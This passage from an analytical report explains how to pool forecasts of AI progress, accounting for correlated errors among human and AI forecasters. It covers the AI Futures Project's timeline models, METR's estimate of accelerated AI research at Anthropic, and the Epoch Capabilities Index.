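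The Millennium forecasts fit this pattern closely. People had solved one problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution, counting from the time of the survey, would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. LEAP's medians were 10% and 20%. Many panellists with low forecasts cited the historical rate, but those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or thought AI had made it irrelevant.

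There is less direct evidence of forecasters copying one another, but LEAP's panellists do cite the same public statements. Many of the more optimistic panellists mentioned a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind about being close to solving a Millennium problem, and many of those forecasting electricity use started from the same published projections. Recruiting from several professions also produced little variety. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and these were rarely statistically significant.

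Individual panellists did disagree a great deal. Disagreement between them accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the rest. An official might take this as a sign of independence, but people can disagree widely and all be on the same side of the truth. An identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use for ensembles makes the point precisely:

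squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Disagreement among forecasts improves their average most when they fall on both sides of the outcome. With forecasts of 27%, 31% and 38% (close to the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of LEAP's experts for FrontierMath in 2025) and an outcome of 41%, the individual squared errors average 102. The forecasts' squared distances from their own mean of 32% average 21. Subtracting 21 from 102 leaves 81, the squared error of the mean, which misses the outcome by nine points. Forecasts of 30%, 40% and 53% would have had slightly smaller individual squared errors, averaging 89, and their mean would have been exactly right.

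### Whether AI systems add independent forecasts

AI systems now predict ordinary short-range events, such as whether a politician will announce a candidacy by a given date, about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the comparison used human forecasts from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

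The official could collect hundreds of such forecasts for little money, but they would provide much less information than hundreds of independent forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro quotes a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Possible reasons for the models' high correlation include overlapping training text, similar methods of training on human feedback, and similar designs, but the experiment couldn't separate them.

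Part of that correlation comes from luck. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, every forecaster who said about 30% misses by 70 points in the same direction, even though none of them made a mistake. We can roughly correct for this using the Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If that score is about equal to the unavoidable error, subtracting it from the models' variances and covariances lowers the correlation to about 0.5, which makes the three models worth 1.5 independent ones. The correction matters for deciding whether better sources could help, but it doesn't make the pooled forecast more accurate, because averaging can't remove shared bad luck either.

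Newer models show the same pattern. Aitchison and colleagues combined forecasts from five models on 113 questions, using five forecasts per question, and tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing those forecasts among the models. The best combination used four of the five models. The researchers then excluded each of the four in turn and found the best combination without it. Excluding xAI's Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 0 is a constant answer of 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points each, because either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts resembled the others' least. The ranking of these drops is more reliable than their exact sizes, since the researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no margins of error.

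Better models may not make more independent errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, cites a comparison of more than 300 language models. In that comparison, the larger and more accurate models had the most highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some systems also copy the crowd directly. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) notes that all the leading systems in his comparison receive the crowd's estimate as an input on prediction-market questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or merely repackage market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the concern is reasonable. If a system's forecast gives 70% of the weight to the crowd's estimate and 30%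 to its own, averaging that forecast equally with the crowd's gives the crowd 85% of the weight.

Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year so far. Spiro suggests that the models may have learned human biases from their training text, because the subjects on which they are biased now are largely the same ones on which people's forecasts were most biased before ChatGPT's release. This evidence is tentative, since the comparison covers only five subject categories.

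Adding more systems is therefore a poor way to add independence. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the best ten, but the weaker bots' lack of skill could explain this as easily as correlated errors could. Giving systems different evidence seems more promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents with separate evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantially than agents that shared the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

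### Four tests

The easiest test, which needs no past results, is for the official to list the data, trends and earlier forecasts behind each forecast and count the overlap. If each forecast depends on *k* equally important inputs with independent errors, and two forecasts share *j* of them, the correlation between their errors is j/k. The AI Futures forecast of the Automated Coder uses time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of engineers. Another forecast that used time horizons, revenue and an expert survey would share two of three inputs, which suggests a correlation of about 0.67. Two extrapolations of one trend may share nearly all their inputs, even if their authors work separately.

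If forecasters have a track record, the official can correlate each pair's past errors, using only questions both people answered. Errors in hours, dollars and percentages first need a common scale, for example by dividing each error by the spread of all forecasts on that question. The official then averages the correlations over all pairs and puts the result into the effective-number formula. The official also needs to record the average error separately, because correlations don't measure whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

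Another test is to drop one source at a time, either a person or an input, and pool the remaining forecasts. Suppose five forecasters give median dates of 2030, 2031, 2032, 2040 and 2050, and the first three all rely on METR's time horizons. The median is 2032. Removing any one person moves it by at most four years, but removing everyone who relies on time horizons moves it to 2045. The test shows that the early median depends on forecasts that share an input, though without past outcomes it can't show which date is better.

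The last test changes an assumption that everyone shares. In the 2025 revenue forecasts, many people assumed that sales would double or triple. That range appeared to reflect their uncertainty, but sales grew 4.8-fold. Testing growth twice as fast as anyone assumed would have shown how narrow the range was.

The official can add the result of such a test to the pooled forecast. If the assumption fails with probability *p*, and failure would move the date by *d* years, the extra variance is

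p(1 − p)d²

Suppose the pooled date is 2040, with a standard deviation of five years, and there is a 25% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and that correcting it would make the date eight years earlier. The mean date moves to 2038. The variance rises by 12, from 25 to 37, which raises the standard deviation to about six years.

If the tests reveal groups of similar forecasts, the official should average within each group first and then across the groups, so that a method doesn't get more weight just because more forecasters use it. Correcting a shared bias is riskier, because forecasters may have already corrected it themselves. By spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters had raised their ratings of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly (0.20 and 0.39 levels on the ten-level scale). Todd forecast frontier-company revenue of $225 billion for the end of 2026 and now thinks that may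 be too high. A fixed upward correction would improve LEAP's forecasts but make Todd's worse.

### How uncertain the correlation is

Few forecasts of AI progress have resolved, so any estimate of *r* is itself very uncertain. Suppose two forecasters' past errors have a correlation of 0.6. A standard approximation gives these 95% ranges for the true correlation, and for the effective number of ten forecasts if every pair had that correlation:

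| Resolved questions | Range for *r* | Effective number of ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 | 1.1 to 10 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 2.0 |

(The first row stops at ten, since ten forecasters can't all have strongly negative correlations with one another.)

The 2025 survey had eight usable questions, too few for the official to tell ten independent forecasts from one. Averaging over many pairs of forecasters helps less than it might seem to, because every pair answered the same questions. The table also optimistically assumes that the questions are independent. When models improve unexpectedly fast, scores in mathematics, programming and computer use tend to rise together, so eight questions from one year may contain little more information than two or three independent ones.

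The official should therefore try a low and a high value of *r*. If ten forecasts of an arrival date each have a typical error of ten years, their average has a typical error of 6.1 years when *r* is 0.3 and 9.1 years when *r* is 0.8. Treating the ten as independent would give 3.2 years.

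## Weighing several forecasting models of the same event

Some forecasts come from explicit models, which calculate a date or a probability from a set of assumptions. Modellers usually publish their inputs, which makes shared errors easier to trace. But a model's output doesn't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. Someone has to adjust the output for that, just as people can lower their confidence in their own forecasts to allow for mistakes in their reasoning.

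### Epoch AI's review of 2023

In 2023 Epoch AI compared ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI, which did not all define the event the same way. Five came from models, and five were judgments by surveyed researchers, groups of forecasters or individuals. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate, and each judgment by how likely they thought its source was to be well calibrated.

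| Model | What it extrapolates | Average weight | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's "biological anchors" | Computing power needed for AI, estimated from brains, genomes and evolution | 0.50 | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | The record of research so far, treated as a series of failed attempts | 0.28 | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | Past shifts to much better methods of economic production | 0.16 | 8% | 21% |
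| Insights-based model | The share of necessary discoveries already made | 0.03 | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards scanning and simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 25% | 88% |

Because the models start from different assumptions, Epoch AI combined them with a weighted linear pool:

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + … + w₅P₅(t)

Here wᵢ is the weight on model *i*, and Pᵢ(t) is the probability that the model gives for year *t*. The result was 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. (The table's own figures give 29% and 51%, probably because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each model before averaging.)

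Epoch AI combined the judgment-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, because those forecasters had already considered everything they knew. This gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2045. Epoch AI also re-aggregated the individual forecasts of eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record. It fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined them using the same mean. The result was 60% by 2050, slightly different from the team's own figure.

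The models' combined result depends heavily on whose weights are used. Applying each staff member's weights separately to the table gives results from 16% to 41% by 2050. The averaging method matters less for 2050, although Epoch AI warned that it matters even more than the weights. With the average weights, switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result only from 29% to 24%.

The formula assumes that exactly one of the five models is right, since the weights add up to 1 and leave no chance that all five are wrong. The far earlier dates in the judgments suggest that this was a real omission, and Epoch AI inferred that forecasters were using information that none of the models contained. The two lists also overlapped. One of the five judgments was Cotra's personal forecast, with a median of 2040, which Cotra had produced by changing the inputs to the biological anchors model, whose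 original median was 2052. Staff who gave the model a high weight tended to do the same for the personal forecast.

### Three methods for dating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update is a more recent example. The project's model simulates the growth of *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gains from better software. The model originally used only time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The update added two more methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

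The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one scale. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead extrapolated this relationship to the revenue they guessed would correspond to an Automated Coder. They expected revenue growth to slow, so they used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold. The method doesn't separately track other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers.

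All three gave uplift the most weight. They thought the uplift required for an Automated Coder was clearer than the required revenue or time horizon, and that uplift was growing more steadily than time horizons. But uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

A simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is *u* today and must reach *U*, and (uplift − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

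d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028, the date in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Inputs | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
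|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the uplift needed for an Automated Coder from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, even though this input looks like the most speculative. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters far more. The figure of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thought that range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

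The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned a model ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo thought that staff probably exaggerated, but that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. That is right if staff overstate the *gain* from AI by the same factor each time. However, the surveys differed, since the 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

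One reader of the August post objected that even a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without engineers. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5%, the work takes one-twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20. But a company that fires its engineers will finish nothing if AI can't do that last 5%. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task. That may well be true, but the uplift data alone can't show it.

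Each author chose weights for the three methods and then adjusted the combined result for anything the model left out. Their final forecasts, which assume no slowdown, were:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

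### How much the agreement was worth

The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors called "a somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, so the agreement was not deliberate. The authors acknowledged that they might still have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing uplift inputs for the full one.

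A bigger problem is that each method supplied only one input to the same larger model, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model, including its forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, was common to all three. Suppose the methods put an Automated Coder 24, 26 and 28 index points above today's best AI. At 15 points a year, the growth rate the August model started from, the waits are 19, 21 and 22 months. If progress then speeds up to 29 points a year, they fall to 10, 11 and 12 months. The methods agree just as well in both cases, so their agreement is no evidence about the growth rate. (The full model lets growth change over time, but it applies the same changes to every method.)

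The official can still learn something about the requirement itself from the agreement, since revenue, time horizons and uplift are different measurements. But the same few people guessed the inputs, so the three methods' errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.7, the three methods are worth about 1.25 independent forecasts by the effective-number formula.

Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method, which compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to 75%. The scenario began in April 2025 and had coding automated by the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 1.75/0.75, or 2.3 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, it takes until early 2028. Kokotajlo called this "interesting convergence" and moved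 the Automated Coder forecast one month earlier because of it. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had helped write the scenario, and its pace depends partly on their own uplift estimates, so this method is hardly independent evidence.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

Less than three months after the August update, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented evidence that contradicted an assumption shared by all the methods. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their public measurements use Anthropic's own version of the capability index and include results for unreleased models.

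According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

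*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

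Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. This is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal and AI accounts for about 80% of that. Using the estimate of 1.4 would give 1.3, and an overall pace of 3 would give 2.6. In August, even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the fastest in their model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%.

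The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier he had seen Anthropic's own estimate of at least 1.5. He argued that anyone who now had to revise their forecast substantially had been making a mistake.

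The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The project said this was largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that revision went in the wrong direction. Using three methods in August couldn't reveal such an error, because all three depended on an assumption about that speedup.

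### The extrapolations of November 2026

After METR's report, all the authors moved to 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues supported the new forecast with six methods:

| Method | Main inputs | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
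| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift | Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per index point | Capability index and estimates of past speed-ups | July or December 2027 |
| Simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Assumption that better software alone can produce runaway progress | During 2027 |
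| Filtered AI Futures Model | August model and METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasts appear to agree more than they did in August, but most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of it. If Anthropic's index exaggerates recent progress, the research-taste extrapolation and the filtered model will both predict dates that are too early. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, so will the labour extrapolation and one version of the extrapolation per index point.

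Forecasts by different people can rely on the same inputs. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which gives near-full automation of research by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of automation levels seems to use the same graph as Todd's, so an official who treated the two forecasts as independent would count that graph twice.

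The filtered model needs particular care. Lifland and colleagues kept the August model and its ranges of possible inputs, but used only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, because the simpler extrapolations mostly ignore how automation speeds up later research. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had a speed-up that large, so the method relies on rare combinations of inputs to a model that had just failed. The method can't account for causes of the acceleration that the model leaves out. It is also sensitive to the choice of filter. Adding the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026 made the forecast later, because speed-ups then appeared to be growing more slowly.

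They offered the analysis quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said it might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. They also tested several explanations for the August model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers also seem to support one another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result in three steps:

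1. Progress depends on both training compute and software. If overall progress has doubled in speed with no extra growth in compute, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as productive.
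3. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace requires still more, perhaps a tenfold uplift today.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra thought matched surprisingly well. The match is weaker than it looks, because small changes in the calculation's starting point produce large changes in its result. Cotra's initial assumptions imply that software accounts for half to two-thirds of normal progress. If AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, software must be improving about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as normal, and squaring this gives a labour uplift of only 2.1 to 2.6 before the third step. Kwa (2026) used different evidence, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff added per day, and concluded that uplift from coding agents alone was above 2, which is consistent with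 either figure. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

The staff reports, code counts and benchmark results have different weaknesses, so together they make it likely that research at Anthropic has sped up. They don't show how much it has sped up, and they all describe one company.

### Groups before members

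The official can group models by their shared inputs, as with people's forecasts, and should also check whether the models feed into the same larger model. Models belong in the same group if one mistaken input would shift all their forecasts in the same direction.

In the November set, the research-taste extrapolation, the extrapolation per index point and the filtered model could form one group, because all three depend on the recent acceleration. Staff reports and Anthropic's automation graph would each form their own group. We leave out Davidson's model because it gives only a year. If we use the midpoint wherever a method gives two dates, a plain average of the five methods is early October 2027. Averaging within groups first, then across them, gives mid-December.

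Grouping moves the date by only about two months because the methods give similar dates. It matters much more when the official adds a source with a very different date, such as the LEAP panel, whose converted median for AGI is about 2057. Differences in definitions and conditions explain some of the gap, but far from all of it. LEAP's experts also answered before METR's report.

Suppose the official treats TED-AI as a near match for the target and, after allowing for a slowdown, reads the AI Futures forecast of 35–65% as 40% before 2028. LEAP's converted curve reaches 20% by 2039, so suppose it gives 3% before 2028. If each of the six November methods counted as a separate forecast of 40%, the average with LEAP would be 35%. Treating the AI Futures methods as one group and LEAP as another, with equal weight, gives 22%. If the official thought LEAP's answers were out of date and gave it a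 quarter of the weight, the average would be 31%. The official should spend time on the weights between groups, which matter far more here than the weights within them. The report to decision makers should show both forecasts as well as the average.

The official also needs to keep some weight for the possibility that none of the models is right. If this weight is *u*, the models together give a probability of P_M, and the official would give P₀ if all of them were wrong, then

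P = (1 − u)P_M + uP₀

Halstead made an adjustment like this in August. The model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which seemed too confident, so Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. That is the same as giving 20% weight to an unknown alternative that puts the chance at 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. In the LEAP example, giving 20% weight to an alternative that puts the chance at 10% before 2028 would lower the equal-group forecast from 22% to 19%.

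Choosing *u* takes judgement, but a model's history can help. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. These changes followed the three-to-five-year shift between the project's two models. A weight of 20% therefore seems modest for a forecast that depends on this model alone.

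The weight should rise when a model does badly. Suppose the official starts with 80% on the August model and 20% on "none of these", and the unknown alternative gives a 20% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. If that speed-up certainly happened, the model's new weight is

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

But METR's estimate is uncertain, so the model's weight should drop less. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the speed-up was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The chance of METR's report is then 12% under the model and 20% under the alternative, and the model's weight falls to 71%. Filtering the simulations, as Lifland and colleagues did, updates the inputs but leaves the model's weight unchanged. An official who uses the filtered date of February 2027 should therefore also lower the model's weight.

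## Reducing many benchmark scores to one capability scale

Several models of AI timelines extrapolate a capability index, which is one number per AI model, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Averaging the scores would be simpler, but it gives misleading results because models take different tests. Epoch AI lists these scores for two OpenAI models:

| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Average of available scores |
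|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | none | 46.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | none | 77% | 11% | 44% |

GPT-4 has the higher average, although o3-mini beat it by 77% to 1% on the only test that both took. GPT-4's average includes an easy test, and o3-mini's includes a very hard one.

Giving every model the same tests would help only briefly. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too close to 100% to be compared. A very hard test can't be used to compare weaker models, because they all score zero. Percentages on different tests also have different baselines. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, for example.

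### How the Rosetta Stone method works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve, of the same kind that METR fits for time horizons, links them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. Educational testers use similar mathematics, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

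If one model has been tested on two benchmarks, its scores make it possible to compare models tested on only one or the other. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. On the curve, 88% puts A 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 12% puts it 2 units below the second's, so the second benchmark is 4 units harder. If model B was tested only on the second and scored 50%, it is 2 units more capable than A and should score about 98% on the first.

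Real scores are too noisy for such exact steps, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. They chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Their data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, after leaving out models with fewer than four scores. The scores can't determine where the scale starts or how big its units are. For example, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

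On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fitted curves account for about 86% of the variation in scores. Among models that set a record on release, capability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues did not use dates or computing power in the fit, so it did not assume steady growth.

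The rate depends little on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The period matters more, and adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42. A forecast made in September 2024 would also have been slightly too low, because it would not have included the effect of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

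### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the paper's units is therefore about 24 points on the index, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model. For o1-mini, OpenAI's first small reasoning model, the 90% range is 133 to 138.

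| Date | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 161 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The June figure comes from the news site ProPakistani, and the September figure from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported the record of 174, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched a few days later.

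Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that trend reaches about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points, or five months, ahead of the trend.

The November newsletter also gave GPT-6 Astra 169 points, although Lee had given it 166. This is probably because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if its own scores don't. The three-point difference equals more than two months of progress at the earlier trend. Anyone who forecasts that the index will reach 180 by a certain date should therefore say which version of the index will be used to resolve the forecast.

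### From a capability forecast to benchmark scores

The formula can also convert a capability forecast into expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

Suppose the best model is at 140, and the official forecasts a gain of 14 points over the next year, give or take four. At the central forecast of 154, the expected WeirdML score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 8.6)), or 67%. The other scores follow in the same way:

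| Index | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (now) | 39% | 24% |
| 150 (low forecast) | 59% | 72% |
| 154 (central forecast) | 67% | 86% |
| 158 (high forecast) | 73% | 93% |

The same gain in capability raises the ARC-AGI score by more than twice as many percentage points as it raises the WeirdML score. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI could easily think AI was advancing twice as fast as WeirdML scores suggest.

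Individual models' scores will differ from these expected scores. If the typical difference is 10 percentage points where the expected score is 50%, roughly Epoch AI's starting assumption, it is about 9 points where the expected score is 67%. The uncertainty of four index points changes the WeirdML forecast by about 7 points either way, so even a perfect forecast of capability would leave most of the uncertainty about this one score.

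The slope also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of 2.77/α, which is about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rises 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

### How much one general factor explains

A single scale makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, and they generally are. A January 2026 analysis by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found that benchmark scores correlate well even across domains. In the Rosetta Stone paper, capability alone accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

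Ho and colleagues also describe a 2025 analysis of nearly the same data, in which Greg Burnham found that two factors explain most of the variation. The first roughly matches their capability number. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

Part of the correlation reflects time. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks tend to rise together across several years of models, even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. Between models of similar age, the overall score can give the wrong order for a particular skill. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee reported that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics.

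The official can't use these separate figures to judge whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering in the long run. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each figure to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The figures can show a sudden jump or one company's strengths, but the official has to go back to the benchmarks to compare long-run progress.

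A general factor among AI models is also weak evidence of how their abilities compare with people's. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the factor exists because large language models resemble one another, just as human brains do. If AI models took IQ tests, or people took AI benchmarks, the scores would be much less informative. A model could therefore have a very high index score and still lack some ability that nearly every office worker has.

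### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain on the index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the size of a step depends on the assumed curve. On an S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the two steps are equal. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted their data as well as the S-shaped curve. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the broad trend would look much the same with another curve.

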